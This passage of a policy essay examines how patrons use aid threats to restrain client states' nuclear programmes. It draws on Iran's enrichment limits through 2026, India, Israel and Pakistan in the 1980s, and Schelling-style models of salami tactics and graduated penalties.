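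Inspectors visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. The IAEA could lower its figure for that quantity, but if it halved the amount for plutonium, inspectors would have to come about twice as often, and Moore notes that the agency is chronically short of money. The figure therefore depends partly on how much inspection governments will pay for.

For uranium, the significant quantity also changes abruptly at the conventional boundary of 20 percent enrichment. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at or above that boundary and 75 kilograms below it. One significant quantity is therefore 125 kilograms of uranium at exactly 20 percent enrichment, but about 377 kilograms at 19.9 percent.

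President Obama's "no weapon" line and Prime Minister Netanyahu's "no capability" line reflected a disagreement about what a country does once it has enough material for a bomb. Hymans and Gratias found that the hawks' best argument was that inspectors can follow uranium through a plant, but outsiders may lose track of what a country does after it has enough for a bomb. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, said he did not know how anyone would verify that a country at the threshold had not assembled a weapon. The hawks therefore wanted to stop Iran at the last stage they could reliably see.

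Hymans and Gratias, who expected Iran to test, took the absence of a test as good evidence that it had no bomb. They thought Israel's silence had depended on an unusual combination of circumstances, including French test data, a discreet and well-organised state, and American help in keeping quiet. Iran had none of these. Their forecast is reasonable, but it concerns one government's habits, and a patron relying on it would be assuming that the next government had the same ones.

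### India's "peaceful" explosion

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. This sounded less odd then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had also experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining. The NPT already banned any "other nuclear explosive device" as well as weapons, but India had never signed it.

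If testing a nuclear device makes a country a nuclear power, India became one in 1974. Levite and Dalton instead place India at the threshold before that test and probably for well over a decade after it, until its leaders decided in the late 1980s or early 1990s to begin making weapons. India tested again in 1998, this time openly for weapons, and Hymans and Gratias report that its engineers needed several more months of work and a missile test before they were confident in what they had. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India is still not a nuclear-weapon state, because it first tested after the treaty's 1967 cutoff.

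Even a nuclear test, the clearest event on the path to a bomb, did not settle whether India had one. A country can test a device and stop there, as India did for years, or build weapons without openly testing, as Israel did.

India is also a rare case in which suppliers could have punished a country right after a visible explosion. Its plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, both provided for peaceful purposes. Canada suspended its nuclear help within days and ended it in 1976. The United States kept sending fuel for a power station near Bombay into 1980. Both governments had seen the same explosion, but the United States had more reasons to overlook it, including a supply contract and a wish to keep some influence over what India did with the spent fuel.

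### What Washington asked of its clients

Premise 1 concerns what a patron demands from states that rely on it, and the record on this is mixed. In some cases Washington applied the demand for "none" to a stage well before the bomb. It pressed South Korea to cancel a French reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s and obtained a promise from Taiwan in 1976 not to reprocess. The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 and gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. These demands fit premise 1 well because whether a country has a reprocessing plant is a yes-or-no question, which left little to argue about.

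The early line made sense with Taiwan because Taiwan wanted to stop just short of the later one. Levite and Dalton note that Taiwanese officials were explicit from early on that they sought threshold status. A patron that cared only about finished bombs would not have objected until it was nearly too late.

The United States treated Japan differently. The Carter administration wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, but Japan had just finished building a plant at Tokai. In 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. This was a graded target, negotiated with a close ally that depended on the United States for its defence and much of its nuclear fuel. Washington could accept a graded limit because it did not expect Japan to make a bomb, so an extra tonne mattered little.

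Hymans and Gratias, drawing on the historian Avner Cohen, describe the 1969 understanding between President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir as American tolerance of Israel's bomb so long as Israel did not acknowledge it publicly. The United States kept supplying aid and weapons. The demand was still binary, but it now concerned what Israel said and showed, and Israel has kept to it for more than fifty years. A salient line between a patron and a client can evidently last for decades, even when it no longer prevents what the patron first objected to.

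### Iran from 2015 to 2026

Iran is the fullest example of a nuclear target defined by quantities. It was an adversary under sanctions throughout, never a client that relied on American protection or supplies, so its history is evidence about the form of the target but not about how well threats based on dependence work.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran agreement had a single figure in mind when they set its separate caps. That figure was breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it stopped following the rules. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year, which would be long enough to notice a violation and respond.

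Under the caps, Iran would need roughly that year. Producing a significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work, by the formula used earlier and with the same 0.3 percent left in the waste. One of Iran's older centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year, so the 5,060 centrifuges the agreement allowed would need about fourteen months. Starting with the permitted 300 kilograms of low-enriched material would save enough work to cut the time to about a year.

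The negotiators could have allowed more centrifuges and a smaller stock of enriched uranium and achieved much the same result. Small excesses mattered little. Twice in 2016, inspectors found that Iran had slightly more heavy water, which some reactors use, than the 130 tonnes the agreement set. The second excess was about a tenth of a tonne. Iran shipped the surplus abroad and the agreement remained in force.

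President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran passed the limits in steps. In July 2019 its stock of enriched uranium exceeded 300 kilograms, and days later it enriched beyond 3.67 percent. It reached 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent that April. No single step gave it a bomb, but together they nearly eliminated the breakout time. Because so little enrichment work remains after 60 percent, the same 5,060 old centrifuges could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in little more than a week. By 2023 American officials were putting the breakout time at one or two weeks.

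Just before the war of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives a matching estimate of up to ten bombs, which the IAEA's director general gave to the Associated Press. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June anyway, and the United States joined nine days later.

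Iran had not crossed the line set by Obama's test when it was bombed, but the attackers had in practice adopted Netanyahu's test. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, describes the resulting dilemma for a threshold state, whose closeness to a bomb may deter enemies from pressing it too hard but also gives them a reason to attack before it finishes one.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left outsiders able to see much less. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Inspectors would normally verify its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium every month, but they have not been able to since June 2025. A day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly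 where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the fighting. Its nuclear paragraph, in the text that Iran Watch published as the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), contains both kinds of target. Iran reaffirms that it "shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". It also agrees that its enriched stock will at minimum be diluted on site under inspection, by a method the parties have yet to settle. Enrichment itself is left for later talks. The two sides easily agreed on the binary promise, which Iran had already made by joining the NPT, but they could not agree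 on the quantities.

The memorandum also commits Iran to keep its programme as it is until there is a final deal, but with inspectors shut out, nobody outside Iran can say what state the programme is in. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the IAEA had noticed regular vehicle traffic around the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is thought to store its enriched uranium. Iran could be moving the material, but the traffic could also mean very little.

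Washington's demand has also become less clear. The administration had earlier insisted on zero enrichment, which is also a demand for "none", but at a much earlier stage than the bomb. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance asked instead for "something meaningful" on enrichment capacity. DeCamp (2026), in *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment*, took this as a sign that Washington might settle for a reduction. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) suggested that Vance might only have been describing a first step. An Iranian negotiator could reasonably wonder whether the target was zero, a limit not yet specified, or a gesture.

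By early December there were no significant negotiations. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 4 December that Iran wanted Washington to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before any meeting, and that Trump would not decide on next steps before the new year. Sources also disagree about whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association treats the June memorandum as having ended it, while in November RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) described the conflict as unsettled, although large-scale fighting had mostly stopped.

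### What Washington could see

Premise 2 holds that the patron could see a breach, which is now nearly true for tests. Hymans and Gratias judge that the worldwide network of sensors essentially rules out secretly testing a new bomb to confirm that it works. Preparations for a test can be detected even earlier. In 1977 Soviet and then American satellites spotted a test site that South Africa was building in the Kalahari desert, before the country had produced any highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Both superpowers pressed South Africa to stop, and it did not test there.

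Clients should be even easier to watch, which is probably the best argument for premise 2. A patron often supplies the reactors, trains the engineers and stations its own people in the country. The United States learned of South Korea's weapons programme in the 1970s, when it was in its early stages. In Taiwan, the deputy head of the main nuclear research institute was secretly working for the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and within weeks Washington had pressed Taiwan into closing the reactor it was most worried about.

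However, detecting a test is of limited use if the patron wants to prevent a bomb. An uncertain chance of detecting the programme early can deter the client more effectively, if the patron is more likely to act at that stage. The client in the earlier example values its patron's support at 100 and a bomb at 20, and has a one-in-ten risk of losing the support even if it complies. Suppose the patron is certain to detect a test, but would then impose a cutoff only one time in four, because it would want good relations with a new nuclear power. The right-hand side of the inequality is (0.25 − 0.10) × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, so the client builds the bomb. If the patron instead has only an even chance of detecting the programme early, but would act on what it found seven times in ten, the figure is (0.35 − 0.10) × 100 = 25, and the client complies.

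Weapons programmes were often much harder to detect than tests. Iraq was an NPT member, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and reported nothing missing. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been trying to enrich uranium in large undeclared plants, partly by an electromagnetic method that Western analysts had dismissed as obsolete. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary traces the reforms of the 1990s to discoveries of this kind. Inspectors had concentrated on material at declared sites. From 1993 they worked on ways to check whether a government's declaration was complete as well as correct, and a 1997 model agreement gives them wider access in states that accept it.

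Syria had been building a reactor in its eastern desert, with North Korean help, for about six years when Israel obtained photographs of the inside in 2007. American analysts were then highly confident that it was a reactor. Even with the photographs, they had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant to separate the plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it for that reason, and Israel destroyed it that September.

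South Africa continued its program after 1977 and secretly built six bombs. The world learned of them only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had already dismantled them. It is still unclear whether South Africa ever tested a bomb. Hymans and Gratias point to circumstantial evidence that it did in 1979, the year an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that experts still argue about.

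Those three countries were not American clients, but American clients have hidden nuclear work too. American inspectors visited Israel's Dimona reactor repeatedly in the 1960s and never found the underground plant that separated its plutonium. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and had enriched about a fifth of a gram of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 percent. The plutonium experiment stayed secret for 22 years, and for most of that time the United States had hundreds of advisers and tens of thousands of troops in the country. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not send the matter to the Security Council, and the American alliance continued as before.

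Intelligence agencies also report programmes that do not exist. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount (2014), in *Misestimation*, reviewed American estimates of sixteen countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons and found that the estimates overstated progress in some and understated it in others. They attributed this partly to politics, bureaucracy and the agencies' habits. In the inequality, a missed breach lowers *p*, while a false alarm, such as the one over Iraq in 2003, raises *r*.

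Christopher Way and Philipp Bleek have each compiled a data set of which states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, and when. The two data sets differ on some of the states and many of the dates. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about definition, such as whether a cabinet discussion, a secret laboratory or an order for a reprocessing plant counts as pursuit. Statistical studies of whether threats worked, including Miller's, depend on such decisions. If scholars with open archives cannot agree on when a state began to pursue a bomb, officials at the time can hardly have seen a clear breach.

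The nuclear record therefore supports a narrower version of the first two premises. "No bomb" gave governments a clear end point, and the test that usually reveals a bomb is hard to hide. But to prevent a bomb, a threat had to work earlier, while a state's progress was a matter of degree and partly hidden. Washington did best with clients when it could set another all-or-nothing limit at an earlier stage, such as no reprocessing plant, and had people close enough to notice a plant being built.

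## Why small breaches can weaken a threat

A patron that cannot find an all-or-nothing limit early enough to be useful has to restrict a quantity instead, and according to premise 5, its threats then lose force. The inequality shows why hidden breaches weaken a threat. The effect of small breaches is harder to explain, because the client also gains little from each one.

Whether a small breach pays depends on both governments' decisions. The client decides whether to breach and the patron decides whether to punish. Leave aside for now the risk *r* that a client loses its support despite complying. The client then complies if

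*b* < *p* × *q* × *L*

with *b* the gain from the breach, *p* the chance of detection, *q* the chance of punishment and *L* the loss, as before. The earlier examples simply assumed a value for *q*, but it depends on the patron's own interests. Let *h* be the harm that punishing would prevent, *v* the value to the patron of a reputation for carrying out its threats, and *c* what the punishment costs the patron itself. The patron punishes if

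*h* + *v* > *c*

If the client can see that this second condition fails, it will put *q* at zero, and it won't matter how much it depends on the patron.

The following invented example uses new figures. A bomb would harm the patron by 100 and is worth 100 to the client. A cutoff would harm the patron by 40 and the client by 200. Reputation doesn't matter, and the patron learns of any breach in time to prevent its harm. If the client has to build the bomb in a single step, the threat is believable, because the bomb would harm the patron more than the cutoff would. The threat deters the client if the probability of being both detected and punished is above 0.5, because the client's expected loss from a cutoff is then more than the 100 that the bomb is worth.

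Now suppose the client splits the work into ten equal steps, each of which harms the patron by 10 and is worth 10 to the client. No single step does enough harm to justify a cutoff, which would harm the patron by 40. A patron that judges each step by itself therefore never acts, and the client ends up with a complete bomb. Even a client that isn't reckless would go ahead, because it sees no chance of a cutoff. A chance above one in twenty would outweigh its gain from a step.

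### Slice by slice

An incremental breach is a series of small violations, each too minor to provoke the penalty. It is usually called salami slicing, a name that goes back to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off one piece of their own party after another. Schelling illustrated the method with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

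The child also has an excuse ready at each stage. Governments do the same when they send a patrol across a border and call it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody objects, they send the next patrol further and cite the first as a precedent.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) models the choice between two rival states. One changes the situation by a limited amount without asking, and the other either accepts the change or retaliates, by force or by other means such as sanctions. The rival accepts when retaliation would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. That is close to the second condition above, except that it counts the future as well as the present. The model yields five circumstances that favour slicing:

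- retaliation would be costly for the rival
- the rival could not easily reverse the change
- the change is cheap to make
- the rival does not expect more of the same
- the state making the change does expect more

A client building a nuclear industry can often arrange most of these. It can finish a plant before announcing it, which makes reversal harder, and describe the plant as the last one it needs.

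Reputation could give the patron enough reason to carry out its threat. In the example, if *v* were more than 30, even a single step would justify a cutoff. But a patron loses little reputation by tolerating a small excess over an arbitrary number. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that convincing commitments usually have to be about a principle, because a scale of numbers offers few good places to stop. A really firm commitment to $2.07½ is hard to imagine when $2.02¼ would be about as good. The patron has more reputation at stake when the limit is a salient one, such as "none".

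### A patron that looks ahead

The ten-step story assumes a patron that doesn't look ahead. A patron that expects all ten steps, and whose cutoff would stop those still to come, should compare the 40 it would lose by acting with the total loss it would prevent, which is 100 at the first step. It should therefore act at once, and a client that understood this would never start.

The patron has to act early. After six steps, only 40 units of harm remain to be prevented, which is no more than the patron would lose by cutting the client off, so it no longer has a reason to act. A client that somehow got that far could finish the remaining steps without being cut off.

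Few patrons can be sure that a client wants to build a bomb. It may want only a fuel industry or a bargaining chip, and stop on its own. Suppose the patron thinks there is some chance that the client will build a bomb, and that no further harm will follow if it doesn't. The expected harm that a cutoff prevents is then the remaining harm multiplied by that chance. The table shows how confident the patron must be that the client will build a bomb before a cutoff is worth the loss of 40.

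| Steps finished | Harm left to prevent | Confidence the patron needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | More than 40% |
| Two | 80 | More than 50% |
| Four | 60 | More than 67% |
| Five | 50 | More than 80% |
| Six | 40 | Even certainty is not enough |

So the patron needs more confidence to act as time passes. It also gets more evidence, because each new step makes an innocent explanation a little less likely. The outcome depends on whether its confidence rises faster than the level it needs. Suppose the patron starts out 20 percent confident that the client wants a bomb, and a bomb-seeker would always take each step. If a harmless client would take each step only half the time, three steps raise the patron's confidence to 67 percent, above the 57 percent it needs by then, so it can act. If a harmless client would take each step 70 percent of the time, five steps raise the patron's confidence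 to only 60 percent, when it needs 80, and it never reaches the required level. A client that wants to advance in small steps should therefore choose ones with a good civilian explanation, which are plentiful in nuclear technology.

*Salami Tactics* describes the same contest over intentions. A state expanding in small steps has good reason to present its aims as limited and legitimate, which helps those in the rival government who would rather do nothing. Hitler, for example, justified taking Austria by appealing to national self-determination. But rivals also tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, and frequent or brazen steps make them more suspicious. Such suspicion is probably weaker between a patron and its client, because officials who have spent years defending an alliance have reasons to believe the innocent explanation.

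Even a patron with no doubts may fail to act if it cannot commit itself. The government in office bears the loss of 40 from a cutoff, while later governments enjoy much of the benefit. A government that expects to leave after three more steps, and cares only about harm during its term, counts 30 in harm from waiting. Because that is less than 40, it leaves the problem to its successor. The successor can reason the same way until the sixth step, when a cutoff would no longer bring any benefit.

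The philosopher Warren Quinn described a purer case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes electric current through him. It has a thousand settings above zero, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each turn looks like a good bargain, because he gains money and feels no worse. But the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

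Quinn's self-torturer can prefer each step to staying where he is and still prefer the start to the finish, so he will never find a reason to stop by comparing one step with the next. Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more turn will look harmless when he gets there. A patron deciding whether to overlook "just this one" is in a similar position, except that it loses 10 from each breach and overlooks it because responding would lose it 40. Unlike the self-torturer, the patron also faces a client that can see it hesitate and choose the next breach accordingly. Quinn's remedy is therefore harder for the patron, which has to convince the client that it will stop overlooking breaches at the point it announced.

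Altman's data on land grabs are some evidence that slicing is rare. States seldom seize land from the same state repeatedly in peacetime, and Altman found only a handful of cases that resemble slicing, including Germany in the 1930s, India and China around 1959 to 1962, Ecuador and Peru over many decades, and several states in the Spratly Islands.

This could mean that victims look ahead and would-be slicers expect them to, or that most states that seize an island wanted only the island. The count also depends on the definition. Altman looked for repeated gains against the same state, while *Salami Tactics* looks for gains at a rival's expense anywhere in a region, and so treats Russia's moves in Georgia and Ukraine as one pattern. Slicing may also be easier for a client than for an invader, because a second hall of centrifuges can look like ordinary growth, while a second invasion is hard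 to explain away.

### Leaving it to chance

A patron whose only penalty is a cutoff can, in principle, make the penalty smaller by threatening only a chance of it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagined having only a grenade when tear gas would have been enough. One could scale down the threat by threatening a certain percentage chance that the grenade would go off, which he called a fractional threat.

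In the invented example, suppose each step carries a 7 percent chance that the patron detects it and cuts off support. The client then loses 14 on average per step, more than the 10 it gains. The patron loses 2.8 on average from the possible cutoff, well below the step's harm of 10. A client that took all ten steps regardless would have about a 52 percent chance of losing its support along the way, just above the 50 percent that deterred it from building the bomb all at once, so splitting the breach into steps would not help it.

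If the client loses the lottery, the patron has to accept a loss of 40 over a step worth 10, and would rather not. Schelling answered that the final decision must lie partly outside the threatener's control. If a driver speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun, both may die in a crash the driver didn't intend. He applied this mainly to war, and saw American troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each connected to some chance of a general war that neither side had chosen.

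It is harder to see how a patron could end its aid by accident, because somebody has to sign the order. The uncertainty would have to come from politics, such as a legislature that may stop the money over the president's objections, or from the president. McDermott and a co-author traced the element of chance in nuclear brinkmanship partly to differences between leaders in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. Schelling likewise suggested that a government that cannot honour every detail of an ambiguous commitment might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable.

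That reputation is dangerous for a patron because it also frightens clients that comply, and threats based on small chances leave very little room for arbitrary behaviour. If we include *r*, the risk set aside above, the right-hand side for one step becomes (0.07 − *r*) × 200. Once *r* reaches 2 percent, this falls to 10, which is no more than the step is worth, and the threat stops working.

### Smaller penalties

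The more direct solution is a penalty that grows with the size or number of breaches. Suppose the patron withdraws a tenth of its support for each step. The patron then loses 4 and the client loses 20, against a step worth 10 to each. The patron is willing to impose the penalty because 10 is more than 4. The client is deterred if the probability of being both detected and punished is above 0.5. Both results are the same as with the undivided bomb, and they would be the same if everything were divided by a hundred instead of ten.

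Schelling proposed this in 1956, using the example of a patron that gives foreign aid to a client. Ending the aid may be so painful to both governments that the client does not believe the threat. A threat to reduce aid slightly for each small misuse of the money is easier to believe, and if the client doubts it at first, a few small cuts may persuade it without much damage. The patron also has a reason to punish that it lacks with a single large threat. A reputation earned in the first round is useful in later ones, so *v* is no longer close to zero.

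Schelling insisted that both the act and the punishment must be divisible. If only the act is divisible, the client has the advantage, because it can proceed in steps too small to trigger retaliation that comes "only in the large economy size". The patron can sometimes divide the act by penalizing preparations that do no harm in themselves. For example, a man who wants to kick a dog can be threatened with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

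He also thought it unwise to define a transgression by a critical amount when the cumulative effect is what matters. This advice and his argument for salient lines suit different penalties, so they need not conflict. A patron that can only impose a cutoff needs a line that everyone would recognise as worth a cutoff. If the patron has a sliding scale of penalties, the limit does not need to be special, and the client gains little by going right up to it, because the 5,001st centrifuge brings only a slightly larger penalty than the 5,000th.

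The client must be able to tell that it has been penalised. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for rebuilding Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not fixed what each country would otherwise have received, and those sums depended on judgement, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling therefore thought the announcement was not very believable.

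A patron can also spread a penalty over time. In June 1945 French forces were occupying part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes, and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. As Schelling recounts, President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it left. The cutoff did little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, and the French had the assurance that they could end it at any time by withdrawing.

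Scaling the breach and the penalty down by ten preserves the threat only if every gain and loss shrinks by the same factor. The patron's losses may shrink by less. If each penalty, however small, also causes a diplomatic quarrel that adds 7 to the patron's losses, then imposing a tenth of the cutoff makes it lose 11 instead of 4, and it lets the step pass. The client's losses may shrink by more. A government that loses a tenth of its aid will cancel its least important projects first, so it may lose 8 instead of 20, and then even certain punishment would not outweigh a gain of 10. Some kinds of support are also hard to divide. A patron can deliver fewer tanks or chips, but it is unclear how it could withdraw a tenth of a promise to defend a country.

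A graduated threat also requires the patron to detect small breaches. If it notices only three in ten, a client threatened with losing a tenth of its support loses 6 on average, and it goes ahead. The patron can compensate, up to a point, by threatening to withdraw more. If it withdraws a fifth of its support, the client loses 12 on average and the patron loses 8, which is still less than the 10 of harm from the breach. But if the patron catches no more than two in ten, any penalty large enough to deter the client would harm the patron at least as much as the breach does. A graduated threat therefore keeps its full force if the penalty divides as finely as the breach and the patron detects small breaches as reliably as large ones. If detection is only somewhat worse for small breaches, a patron with support to spare can make up the difference.

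Slicing also hurts the client, because ten steps give the patron ten chances to notice something. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) shows that if the chance of catching one offence is *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at three in ten and ten steps, that is 97 percent. Stigler expected the chance of being caught to rise further after each arrest, as the police learned the offender's habits. The formula assumes that the steps are detected independently, so it overstates the patron's chances if all ten take place in the same hidden building. Still, a patron that catches one step also learns about the client's intentions, and may then be confident enough to justify a larger penalty.

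### The penalty for a first offence

A patron might try to avoid all this arithmetic by threatening the whole cutoff for the first small breach. That threat would be hard to believe. It would also be unwise, because a client that had already committed a small breach would lose nothing more by committing a larger one. Stigler wrote about this problem in terms of marginal deterrence, which means giving an offender a reason not to commit a worse offence than the one he has already chosen. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand.

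A client can reason like the thief. Suppose the cutoff in the example hurts the client but leaves it able to continue its work, because it has its own engineers and uranium. After the first step, it has lost the full 200. The other nine steps are worth 90 to it and it has nothing more to lose, so it will take them. The patron has used up its leverage when the client has taken only one step toward a bomb. If the patron had withdrawn only a tenth of the 200, the client would still have had 180 to lose.

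*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) argues that steeper differences between penalties encourage people who will break the law anyway to choose less harmful acts. This result assumes that the authorities are equally likely to catch every kind of act. If they can direct their effort at particular acts, the best penalties are equal. This suggests that a patron trying to restrain a nuclear program could use the same penalty for every breach and watch the most dangerous activities most closely. For example, it could watch a reprocessing plant more closely than a university laboratory. Imposing the penalty may still harm the patron more than a small breach would.

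Some breaches may not deserve any penalty. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models people who choose how much of a harmful activity to engage in. It concludes that the law should permit a range of very minor acts and that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm. A patron could follow this advice by openly loosening its limit a little, so that the client knows how far it can go. If the patron just keeps failing to respond, the client has to find that out by experiment.

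Graduated penalties appear to affect ordinary crime. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined the sentences of a representative sample of American prison inmates with state data covering fifty years. Where penalties rose more steeply with the seriousness of the crime, the crimes were less severe. This is an association, and it comes from a setting in which courts routinely sentence the people they convict, whereas a patron has to decide each time whether imposing the penalty is worth the harm to its own interests.

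Nobody seems to have done the equivalent study for states. Altman and Miller hoped their work on nuclear red lines would encourage research on how incremental punishments relate to incremental violations. The data would be hard to collect, since a patron that quietly delays a shipment after a minor breach may leave little record of the breach or the reason for the delay.

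## Pakistan in the 1980s: one dependent state, several limits

Because we lack data on many states, the best evidence on premise 5 comes from cases in which one patron set different kinds of limits for the same client. The United States did this with Pakistan in the 1980s. Most of its limits were all-or-nothing, such as a ban on nuclear tests, but one was a percentage. American officials argued about these limits in secret memos, many of which the government has since declassified.

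### How Pakistan came to depend on American aid

Pakistan started its weapons programme in January 1972, a month after losing the eastern half of the country in a war with India. Perkovich (2006) recounts in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* that Pakistani engineers first planned to use plutonium, and that France agreed in 1976 to sell them a large reprocessing plant. Washington pressed both governments to drop the sale and offered Pakistan 110 attack aircraft if it did. France cancelled the contract in August 1978. By then the engineer A. Q. Khan had returned from the Netherlands with stolen centrifuge designs, and Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta.

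The Symington amendment, an American law, required Washington to cut off aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without opening all their nuclear sites to inspection. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. The United States had demanded no enrichment at all and carried out its threat, but Pakistan, which had little American aid to lose, kept building. By June the State Department thought its efforts had "reached a dead end", according to a cable in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, edited by the historian William Burr. Officials no longer expected to stop the enrichment plant and hoped instead to talk Pakistan out of testing a bomb.

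Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington wanted to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Congress suspended the Symington amendment for Pakistan for five years, and a $3.2 billion package of military and economic aid began in 1982. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) ranks Pakistan as the third-largest recipient of American aid, after Israel and Egypt. *L*, the value of the patron's support to the client, was now large, but so was *c*, the patron's loss from withdrawing it, because the Afghan resistance got its weapons through the Pakistani army's intelligence service.

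Congress kept one nuclear condition, that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb. When a senator asked whether the administration would really cut off aid, Secretary of State Alexander Haig replied that "in all probability" it would.

### The limits of 1982

In the spring of 1982, American intelligence found Pakistani agents trying to buy abroad the metal hemispheres that go into a nuclear bomb. President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Zia conceded in conversation that the intelligence must be right, then called it a "total fabrication" in writing. Walters reported that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met.

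Reagan gave Zia his limits in person in December. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the government's arms control agency, later set them out in a memo to the White House, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986). He was quoting a paper that American officials had handed to Pakistan's foreign minister in May 1984. The United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan did any of these things:

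- assembled a nuclear device
- tested one
- transferred the technology for one
- violated international safeguards, the inspection rules that applied at some of its sites
- reprocessed spent fuel outside those safeguards

Each of these demands sets the limit at zero, and the penalty is explicit. The list is incomplete in Altman's sense because it omits enrichment, the route Pakistan was taking. The enrichment plant at Kahuta could have made material for dozens of bombs without violating any item on the list.

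### The 5 percent letter

American officials tried to close this gap in the summer of 1984, as reports from Kahuta grew more worrying. They wanted Pakistan to enrich uranium only to the low level that ordinary power reactors need. Zia told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich above 5 percent, and Washington set out to get this in writing.

The limit was set at 5 percent because that is about the top of the range for reactor fuel. But Pakistan's only power reactor, near Karachi, ran on natural uranium and needed no enriched fuel. The obvious demand would have been no enrichment at all, but Washington had made that demand in 1979 and given up on it. The new limit accepted the enrichment plant and restricted how highly it could enrich uranium, but not how much it could produce. It also let Pakistan do most of the enrichment work that a bomb requires.

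The agencies agreed on the number but not on the threat. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, published the memo that laid out their choices. The Pentagon preferred to warn Zia that crossing 5 percent would have "the gravest impact". Adelman's agency wanted to say that the United States would terminate its aid. In a note to Reagan on 4 September, Adelman argued that vague language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began to stockpile bomb material. He thought this would be false, because Congress would "move overwhelmingly to end aid". (Congress did nothing of the kind for six years.)

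In a letter sent on 12 September, Reagan told Zia that enriching above 5 percent would have the same significance as the activities they had discussed in 1982, such as unsafeguarded reprocessing, and "the same implications for our security program and relationship".

Accounts differ on whether this was a threat to cut off aid. Burr says that the letter did not directly threaten a cutoff, while Adelman counted the 5 percent limit among the president's "red lines". The letter made the threat by implication. It never mentions ending aid, but Zia's government had had the May paper for four months, and that paper listed a cutoff as the penalty for unsafeguarded reprocessing. Zia could infer the penalty by reading the two documents together, but he could also have noticed that Washington had avoided stating it. The draft talking points for delivering the letter contained no penalty either, and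 they assured him that the United States was "fully committed" to their common effort in Afghanistan.

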